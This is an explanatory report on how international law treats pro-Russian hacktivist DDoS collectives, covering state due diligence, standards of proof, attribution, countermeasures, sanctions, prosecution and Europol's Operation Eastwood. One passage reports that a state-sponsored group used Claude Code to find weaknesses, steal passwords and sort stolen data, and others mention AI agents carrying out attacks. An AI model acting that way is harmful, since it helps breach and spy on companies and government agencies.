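In 2026, legal scholars also applied due diligence to autonomous cyber capabilities, meaning software agents that carry out tasks without real-time human control. They focused on armed conflict, where the duties are more developed. They argued that unpredictable software increases the risk of unintended violations, so a state's duty of care must cover the tool's whole life, from development or purchase to use.

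States should teach civilian hackers the rules, punish violations, and make employees of technology companies aware of humanitarian law. They could also regulate the transfer of tools that nobody could use lawfully. A state that supplies such a tool to another state should monitor its use and limit or stop the supply if the recipient breaks the law.

These wartime duties would bind the state that hosts an AI company much earlier than the Corfu Channel rule, which applies only once the state knows of harmful acts. Their legal basis is also firmer, because nearly every state is a party to the Geneva Conventions. But they apply only to violations of humanitarian law, so they would not help Denmark if an attack on a village waterworks had no sufficient link to the war in Ukraine.

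### The work under way at the UN

Two UN bodies could clarify the peacetime duty. One is the Global Mechanism, a permanent forum on security in cyberspace that replaced a series of temporary groups. At its first substantive session, from 20 to 24 July 2026, Switzerland proposed "state responsibility and due diligence" on behalf of 33 states as one of five legal topics for discussion. Canada was among the 33, although it has not decided whether the duty is legally binding.

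Russia instead pressed for legally binding agreements at the session, in the same week as the ban on the two hacker groups, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by the Russian information security association NAMIB. Pacific island states, including Kiribati, warned against adding obligations before smaller governments have the lawyers to apply the existing ones. The Mechanism's thematic groups were due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to Global Partners Digital (2026). The Mechanism decides by consensus, so it is unlikely to produce a binding rule on hackers soon.

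The International Law Commission is studying due diligence across international law. It added the topic to its programme in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings as special rapporteur. Her first report, which the Commission discussed in 2026, surveyed the history of the concept and identified questions for later reports. Oyarzábal agreed with her that it was too early to decide the legal character of due diligence. He also warned against applying a model developed for pollution to every field.

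In a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, Ridings raised the central question of whether the International Court of Justice has allowed for a general customary duty not to harm other states, or whether due diligence only sets the standard of care for other duties. The first answer would undermine Kenny's main objection, and the second would support it.

The General Assembly's legal committee was due to begin considering the first report on 26 October 2026. Ridings writes in *International Law Commission* that states have been asked for examples of their practice for her second report. A government that has shut down a server or prosecuted a hacker because it believed international law required it to do so could now say so, and such answers would begin to supply the evidence that Kenny finds missing.

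## What proof is needed, and what can an injured state do?

Suppose Denmark believes that a Russian official chose the party websites that NoName057(16) blocked before the November 2025 elections. No treaty sets out how sure Denmark must be before it accuses Russia or retaliates. Some responses require proof against the Russian state, while others require it only against a particular hacker.

### How sure must a government be?

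The International Law Commission deliberately left evidence out of the Articles on State Responsibility, and international courts have no single standard of proof. The experts in the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's report list four standards, from strictest to loosest:

- **Beyond reasonable doubt:** the evidence leaves no room for rational doubt. Criminal courts use this standard.
- **Clear and convincing evidence:** the claim is highly probable.
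- **Preponderance of evidence:** the evidence for the claim outweighs the evidence against it.
- **Prima facie evidence:** the evidence is enough unless the other side rebuts it.

The International Court of Justice requires stronger evidence for graver charges. In the Bosnian Genocide case, it required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, a standard close to proof beyond reasonable doubt. It has never had to choose a standard for a DDoS attack on a bank, but it would probably accept a lower one.

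Most experts favour a sliding scale between governments too, but they base it on the response, so a harsher response should require stronger evidence. Governments describe the required certainty only loosely. The Czech Republic asks for "a sufficient degree of certainty", and Estonia asks for reasonable rather than absolute certainty. Brazil warns that the difficulty of tracing hackers does not justify a lower standard of proof.

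British intelligence analysts use numbers to express how likely their judgements are. In October 2019 hackers defaced thousands of Georgian websites and interrupted television broadcasts. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged it "almost certain", meaning at least 95% likely, that the GRU was responsible, according to the UK government's *UK condemns Russia's GRU over Georgia cyber-attacks* (2020). Because the GRU is a state organ, that one judgement was enough to connect the attack to Russia.

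A case about volunteers has more links to prove. Suppose Denmark is 90% sure that the attackers took a party's website from NoName057(16)'s target list. If they did, it is 90% sure that a manager at CISM, the Russian youth-monitoring centre, wrote the list. If that is also true, it is 90% sure that the manager was acting for the Russian state and not privately. Its confidence in all three links is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. That would meet the preponderance standard but is well below Britain's 95%, which would require about 98% confidence in each link. Courts do not multiply percentages like this, but a case can still be doubtful overall when the evidence on each point is good.

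### What would prove an order?

Messages are the most direct evidence, and outsiders can already see some of NoName057(16)'s. Recorded Future's *Anatomy of DDoSia* suggests that the access key each volunteer needs is meant to hinder researchers, but security firms have still collected the target lists. Clowser, also of Recorded Future, reports a median of 50 targets a day, with a jump to 82 on 6 August 2024, when Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region. The lists are good evidence that the organisers choose the victims, but they do not show whether an official told the organisers what to choose.

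Europol accuses CISM's director and deputy director of paying for the group's servers, which both men deny. Bank records could show whether the money came from CISM's budget, and the date and purpose of each payment would help show whether CISM gave the group orders or only general support.

A defector could explain who was behind a code name or what a vague message meant. CARR's administrators reportedly fell out with the GRU over money, so some of them may have both knowledge and a grievance. A court would want documents to confirm a defector's account, since the defector may be hoping for a lighter sentence.

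Seized servers may hold messages, payment records and the addresses of volunteers' machines. This evidence is also easier to use in public than intercepted messages, because the hackers already know that police have the servers. Publishing an intercepted message would reveal which account a foreign intelligence service was reading. Chatham House adds that governments may not want to disclose evidence they obtained by searching another state's networks without consent. A court might still accept such evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice condemned Britain's unlawful method of collecting evidence but relied on what Britain had found.

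No government that has published a position on international law in cyberspace accepts a legal duty to disclose the evidence behind an accusation. Germany thinks explaining an accusation makes it more legitimate, and Russia argues that states should not blame one another publicly without technical evidence. Keeping evidence secret makes an accusation easier to deny. After the 2019 cyber attack against Georgia, none of the accusing governments published its evidence, and Russia called the accusations "unsubstantiated and politically motivated". According to DFRLab's *Russia’s 2019 cyber attack against Georgia followed by full-spectrum propaganda effort* (2020), Russia routinely exploits such gaps in the public evidence.

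### Has any state named the rule that was broken?

Chatham House slightly overstates the case in finding that no state has explicitly linked a public attribution to a violation of international law. In February 2020 Georgia said that a GRU cyberattack went "against international norms and principles, once again infringing Georgia's sovereignty", as quoted in The Caravel's *Russian Military Unit Behind Huge Cyberattacks on Georgia*. Just Security's *Russian Cyber Attacks Against Georgia, Public Attributions and Sovereignty in Cyberspace* reports that Georgia and the Czech Republic also held that such attacks were "a clear violation of state sovereignty".

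The statements were brief, and the Czech one was a tweet. Georgia's "once again" may also refer to Russia's wider conduct towards the country. But a government that accepts sovereignty as a legal rule and accuses Russia of violating it has named a breach, even if it does not cite an article or ask for compensation.

Most of the other governments that condemned the attack were vaguer. The United States said the attack contradicted Russia's claim to be a responsible actor. Britain called it an attempt to "undermine" Georgia's sovereignty, which is not the same as saying Russia violated it. The Netherlands and New Zealand referred to norms of responsible behaviour. Australia, Canada and Latvia mentioned international law without specifying an obligation.

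Later statements follow a similar pattern. In July 2025, NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* said that several members had blamed the GRU for cyberattacks, and called Russia's activities a threat to the alliance's security. On 13 July 2026, the European Union blamed the FSB's 16th Centre for years of espionage and sabotage.

The EU's statement, published by its diplomatic service (the EEAS) in *Cyber / Russia*, matters more for volunteers. It refers to hacktivists, criminals and companies linked to Russia, "including actors operating under its instructions, direction or control". Article 8 uses the same terms, so the EU came close to saying that some hacktivists' attacks were legally Russia's own. It did not identify which ones or name an obligation that Russia had breached, and only called on Russia to respect international law.

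### Why do governments avoid legal accusations?

Some legal scholars think influential states, above all the United States and Britain, strategically avoid saying which rules a cyber operation broke. A government that accuses Russia of breaking a particular rule accepts that the rule also limits its own hackers. These scholars acknowledge that control is hard to prove, that there is no standard of proof and that no court has automatic jurisdiction, but they argue that powerful states also benefit from leaving the law unclear. Chatham House agrees that some states prefer ambiguity because it leaves them free to conduct cyber operations, and adds that others may fear retaliation or lack the evidence.

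The main reply is that the rules are too uncertain for governments to make confident accusations. Britain's statement on the attack on Georgia fits this explanation. Britain does not recognise a separate rule of sovereignty in cyberspace, and Just Security argues that the attack was neither a use of force nor coercive enough to be an intervention. If both are right, Britain could not have named a rule that the attack broke.

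Legal uncertainty explains less about the conduct of states that accept the sovereignty rule. Before the Georgian accusations, the Netherlands had said publicly that a cyberattack could violate sovereignty, yet it then referred only to non-binding norms. Governments have also helped keep the law uncertain. In negotiations on a UN report adopted in July 2025, they dropped a proposed sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to force, according to The National (2026).

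Britain and the EU attributed the December 2025 attack on Poland's energy system to the FSB, a state organ, so they did not need to prove control over private hackers. The attack damaged equipment, and Britain said it could have cut power to 500,000 people. Most NATO members would probably regard substantial physical damage as a breach of sovereignty, but the EU did not allege one, perhaps partly because 27 governments had to agree on the wording. Even so, the omission seems to reflect a choice not to make a legal accusation more than doubts about the law.

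Uncertainty is a better explanation in cases involving volunteers, because governments often have reason to doubt both whether the attack was the state's act and whether it broke a rule.

### What does AI do to the evidence?

Investigators often link attacks through the programmers' habits, such as reused passages of code, comments in a particular language or repeated mistakes. Code written by AI may instead show patterns typical of the model. If ten collectives ask the same model for a program that deletes files, the results may look alike. A Russian speaker can also ask for comments in fluent English. Participants in a November 2025 workshop on military cyber operations, whose findings the Lieber Institute published, also noted that malware can use AI to rewrite its own code, which makes it harder to detect.

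In the known cases, investigators could still connect AI-written code to a group. BI.ZONE recognised that an AI had written Forbidden Hyena's scripts, but linked them to the group because they were on its server. GREYVIBE's AI-assisted tool had flaws that let researchers watch the group at work. These cases do not show how well a more careful group could hide.

Losing a programmer's style as evidence may not matter much for legal attribution. NoName057(16)'s volunteers all run the same program, so its code does not show which of them launched an attack. An injured state needs to know who chose the target, and programming habits rarely reveal that.

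A company that provides an AI model may have better evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it considered Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. People selected the targets, and Claude then found weaknesses, stole passwords and sorted the data by its intelligence value. Anthropic could follow the operation across targets, which no single victim could do. But such records do not always identify the user. The French-speaking hacktivist, for example, used access keys stolen from other customers.

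Volunteers who use AI agents could also leave evidence of instructions that earlier volunteers did not. When Vu and colleagues compared the IT Army's target lists with recorded attacks, they could not tell why each attacker had chosen a victim. If a volunteer's agent reads a ministry's channel and then attacks a bank, the agent's log may contain the ministry's post, when the agent read it and the decision to attack. The log may also contain any private order from an official that the volunteer pasted in.

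An injured state may not be able to get an AI company's records of how a volunteer used its tools. The company may have deleted them, or a court in its home country may have to approve their release. If the volunteer ran a downloaded model, any logs stay on the volunteer's computer. A government that relies on an AI company's report to accuse another state still needs to see the evidence behind the company's conclusion.

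Investigators can also use AI. According to experts in the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's report, it can help sort large volumes of data but does not change the standard of proof. An analyst must still be able to explain how the evidence leads to the accused, so a model's unexplained conclusion that the GRU was probably responsible would be of little use in court.

### What does each response require?

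An injured state does not have to prove state responsibility before it can respond. The table compares its main options.

| Response | Must it prove a wrong by another state? | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Public accusation or expulsion of diplomats | No | The accusation should have evidence behind it |
| Sanctions on individual hackers | No | The hackers meet the criteria in the sanctions law |
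| Criminal prosecution | No | Proof against the individual, who usually has to be in custody |
| Action on grounds of necessity | No | Grave and imminent danger, and no other way to prevent it |
| Countermeasures | Yes | Proportionate, without force, and aimed at ending or repairing the wrong |
| Claim before an international court | Yes | Both states accept the court's jurisdiction |

A state may use military force in self-defence only against an armed attack, and no known volunteer operation has come close to that threshold. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may use force against private hackers whose host government is unwilling or unable to stop them, or whether the attack must be attributable to a state.

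The UN Security Council can act against threats to peace without a court ruling on responsibility, but any permanent member can block it. Estonia raised the cyberattack on Georgia in the Council in March 2020. Two years later, China and Russia vetoed an American draft resolution on North Korea that described hacking by the country's Lazarus Group.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that an injured state may use to make the wrongdoing state stop and repair the harm. Denmark could, for example, disable a server in Russia that was sending targets to NoName057(16)'s volunteers. Breaking into the server might normally violate Russia's sovereignty, but it would be lawful if Russia was responsible for the attacks and Denmark met the other conditions. The response must be proportionate to the injury. Denmark could instead freeze Russian state assets,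 since a countermeasure need not be a cyber operation.

Before taking countermeasures, Denmark would normally have to call on Russia to stop the attacks and offer to negotiate, although it could take urgent steps to protect its rights. It could not take countermeasures to punish Russia for a DDoS attack that had ended and caused no lasting harm. It would have a better reason to take them during an ongoing campaign.

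If Denmark was wrong about Russia's responsibility, it would itself have broken the law. The risk is greater because NoName057(16)'s organisers rent their control servers. If one of those servers was in the Netherlands, Russia's wrongdoing would not give Denmark permission to break into it, and Denmark would have to ask the Dutch authorities to act.

A state's failure to stop hackers can also justify countermeasures. France and Switzerland say that a state may take them when another state breaches its duty of due diligence. On this view, Denmark would have to prove that Russia knew of serious attacks from its territory and failed to take reasonable steps to stop them, but not that Russia had ordered them. Several governments disagree because they do not accept that the duty is binding in cyberspace.

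Private volunteers have no right to take countermeasures. The Institute of International Relations Prague's *Cyber operations as legitimate collective countermeasures in the current armed conflict* (2022) argues that the IT Army's attacks could nevertheless be Ukrainian countermeasures, because the group received government instructions through its Telegram channel. Anonymous could not rely on the same argument, because there was no evidence that it acted for any state.

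To defend an attack as a countermeasure, Ukraine would have to accept that the attack was its own act. The defence might then excuse a breach of Russian sovereignty, but it would not make an unlawful attack on a civilian bank lawful, because countermeasures do not excuse violations of humanitarian law. Chatham House also considers countermeasures a peacetime remedy, more useful to Ukraine's allies than to Ukraine itself.

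Ukraine's allies might want to take countermeasures on its behalf. Estonia has supported such collective countermeasures, but whether they are lawful remains disputed.

### Necessity

Necessity lets a state take an otherwise unlawful action to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. Unlike countermeasures, it does not require the state to show who was behind the attack. Several European states, the EU and Japan accept that necessity can apply to cyber operations.

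Suppose hackers are shutting down a country's hospitals one after another, using a server in a state that does not respond to requests for help. The injured state might be allowed to disable the server even if it does not know who the hackers are. Disabling it must be the only way to prevent the danger and must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. If the server also runs that state's ambulance service, disabling it would probably be unlawful.

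Most volunteer attacks, such as one that takes a bank's website down for a day, are not dangerous enough to justify a plea of necessity. AI agents could cause serious harm much faster, but a provider may be able to stop them by closing an account, which would give the injured state another way to prevent the harm. The argument for necessity is stronger if the agent runs on a private server that nobody else can shut down in time.

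### The sanctions of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 Britain and the EU imposed their first joint package of cyber sanctions. Britain listed 24 people and organisations, and the EU listed nine people and four organisations. Some of the listings did not concern hacking, according to ComplexDiscovery's *UK and EU impose first simultaneous cyber sanctions*. Ten of Britain's were connected to Rybar, a media operation that Britain accused of spreading false stories about Ukraine and interfering in elections.

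Koroleva (2026) reports in *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* that the EU's list included Z-Pentest. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* lists Yuliya Pankratova and Denis Degtyarenko, the CARR members whom the United States had sanctioned two years earlier.

The EU did not have to decide whether Z-Pentest had really broken with the GRU. According to EUR-Lex, EU cyber sanctions can cover people and organisations that carry out attacks, attempt them, or provide financial, technical or material support. The decision that created the sanctions system states that imposing sanctions does not attribute responsibility to a foreign state. The system cannot target foreign governments. The EU blamed the FSB's 16th Centre for attacks but did not put the Centre itself on the list.

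EU sanctions freeze assets and restrict travel. They may have little effect on a volunteer in Moscow with no money or travel plans in Europe. They could matter more to companies, since European firms are barred from providing funds or economic resources to anyone sanctioned. The EU also sanctioned Media Land and ML.Cloud, companies accused of renting servers to criminals. Sanctioning such companies may disrupt attacks more than sanctioning individual hackers.

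Freezing the assets of a hacker's government, unlike freezing the hacker's own bank account, normally needs justification as a countermeasure, so Denmark would again have to show that the government had broken international law.

### Criminal prosecution

The US prosecutors could win a conviction for hacking even if the court did not accept the alleged links to Russian state bodies. Evidence from a criminal trial could help an injured state prove that officials gave orders.

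The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, could prosecute the gravest cases. Its prosecutor's office published a policy on cyber-enabled crimes on 3 December 2025. The American Society of International Law calls it the first major policy by an international prosecuting authority on how new technologies affect its work. The prosecutor intends to treat crimes committed or assisted by cyber means like other crimes. CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes* notes that the policy does not expand the Court's jurisdiction.

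The policy does not make every volunteer a potential war criminal. In *Individual Criminal Responsibility of Non-State Actors Operating in Cyberspace for War Crimes*, Gabrielli explains that the operation must be connected to an armed conflict and meet the legal definition of a war crime. Helping to stop a village's water pumps during the war might meet both conditions, but briefly blocking a newspaper's website probably would not.

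People who assist can also be responsible. Chatham House gives the example of a private person who provides online surveillance to guide missile strikes that deliberately target civilians. An AI agent could do much of the surveillance, but the person would still have to intend to help with the crime.

Ukraine's security service says it is giving the ICC evidence about the attack on the mobile operator Kyivstar, which it attributes to Sandworm, the GRU's hacking unit. In June 2024, news reports said the ICC was also investigating cyberattacks on Ukrainian infrastructure. These cases concern military hackers more than volunteers, but they would help clarify when a cyberattack is a war crime.

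States have the main responsibility for prosecuting international crimes, and the ICC has no police force of its own. Suspects who remain in Russia are therefore difficult to bring to trial, either in national courts or at the ICC.

### Claims between states

An injured state could also sue the state it considers responsible, for example at the International Court of Justice. Both states must accept the court's jurisdiction, and a state accused of hacking is unlikely to agree after an attack. There must also be a legal dispute between them, so a government that has only called an attack "reckless" may have to state its legal complaint clearly before suing.

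Chatham House expects states to test this option eventually, and thinks hacking may first appear as one part of a larger case. That may suit claims about volunteers, because judges in a case about a war would already be examining the state's orders, payments and contacts with armed groups, and some of that evidence could show who was directing the hackers.

### Operation Eastwood

The best test of policing against a volunteer collective is Operation Eastwood, which targeted NoName057(16) between 14 and 17 July 2025. Europol coordinated 12 countries. Police searched 24 places, questioned 13 people and issued seven arrest warrants. The Moscow Times reports that they seized more than 100 servers and made three arrests, but Censys' *Investigating the Infrastructure Behind DDoSia's Attacks* reports two arrests. Police also warned more than 1,000 suspected supporters that they could face criminal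 charges.

The group recovered quickly. Clowser found that new control servers appeared on the day the operation ended, and dated the group's full recovery to 23 July. Researchers at Vot Tak and RKS.Global counted an average of about 6,300 attack commands a month before Eastwood and 7,708 afterwards, an increase of 22%.

That comparison probably overstates the change. The researchers counted 56,231 commands in the eight months before the police acted and 61,666 in the eight months after, or about 7,030 and 7,708 a month, an increase of only about 10%. The Insider reports that the data start in 2023, so the figure of 6,300 may be an average over a longer period. If so, the group was already sending more than that before the police acted.

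The figures are good evidence that Eastwood did not cause a lasting fall in attack commands. They do not show that the operation made the group more active, because nobody knows how many commands the group would have sent otherwise. Political events also affect the numbers. In 2026 the group ran campaigns linked to the Winter Olympics, military aid to Ukraine and the conflict between Israel and Iran. It also attacked Germany more often, which it described as revenge for the police operation.

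Not every command leads to a successful attack, either. The group claimed 1,530 successful attacks from late October 2025 to mid-March 2026, or about 300 a month. Vot Tak confirmed that some of these were real, but we would need a similar count from before the operation to tell whether the attacks had become more or less effective.

The number of commands also does not show how many volunteers took part. The warnings could have persuaded hundreds of people to leave while the organisers kept sending the same lists to everyone else. A better test would measure the number of active devices and their traffic before and after the operation, and compare NoName057(16) with similar groups that the police did not target.

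Even if the operation did not stop the attacks, it may have had other benefits. Leonid Yuldashev, a cybersecurity expert interviewed by Vot Tak, says that such raids can give police access to a group's internal communications and disrupt its finances. Messages from the seized servers could help show whether CISM's managers were choosing targets for the Russian state.

Yuldashev thinks wider use of services that filter out malicious traffic would be the most effective long-term defence. He estimates that about 80% of websites have some protection and that the rest remain highly vulnerable.
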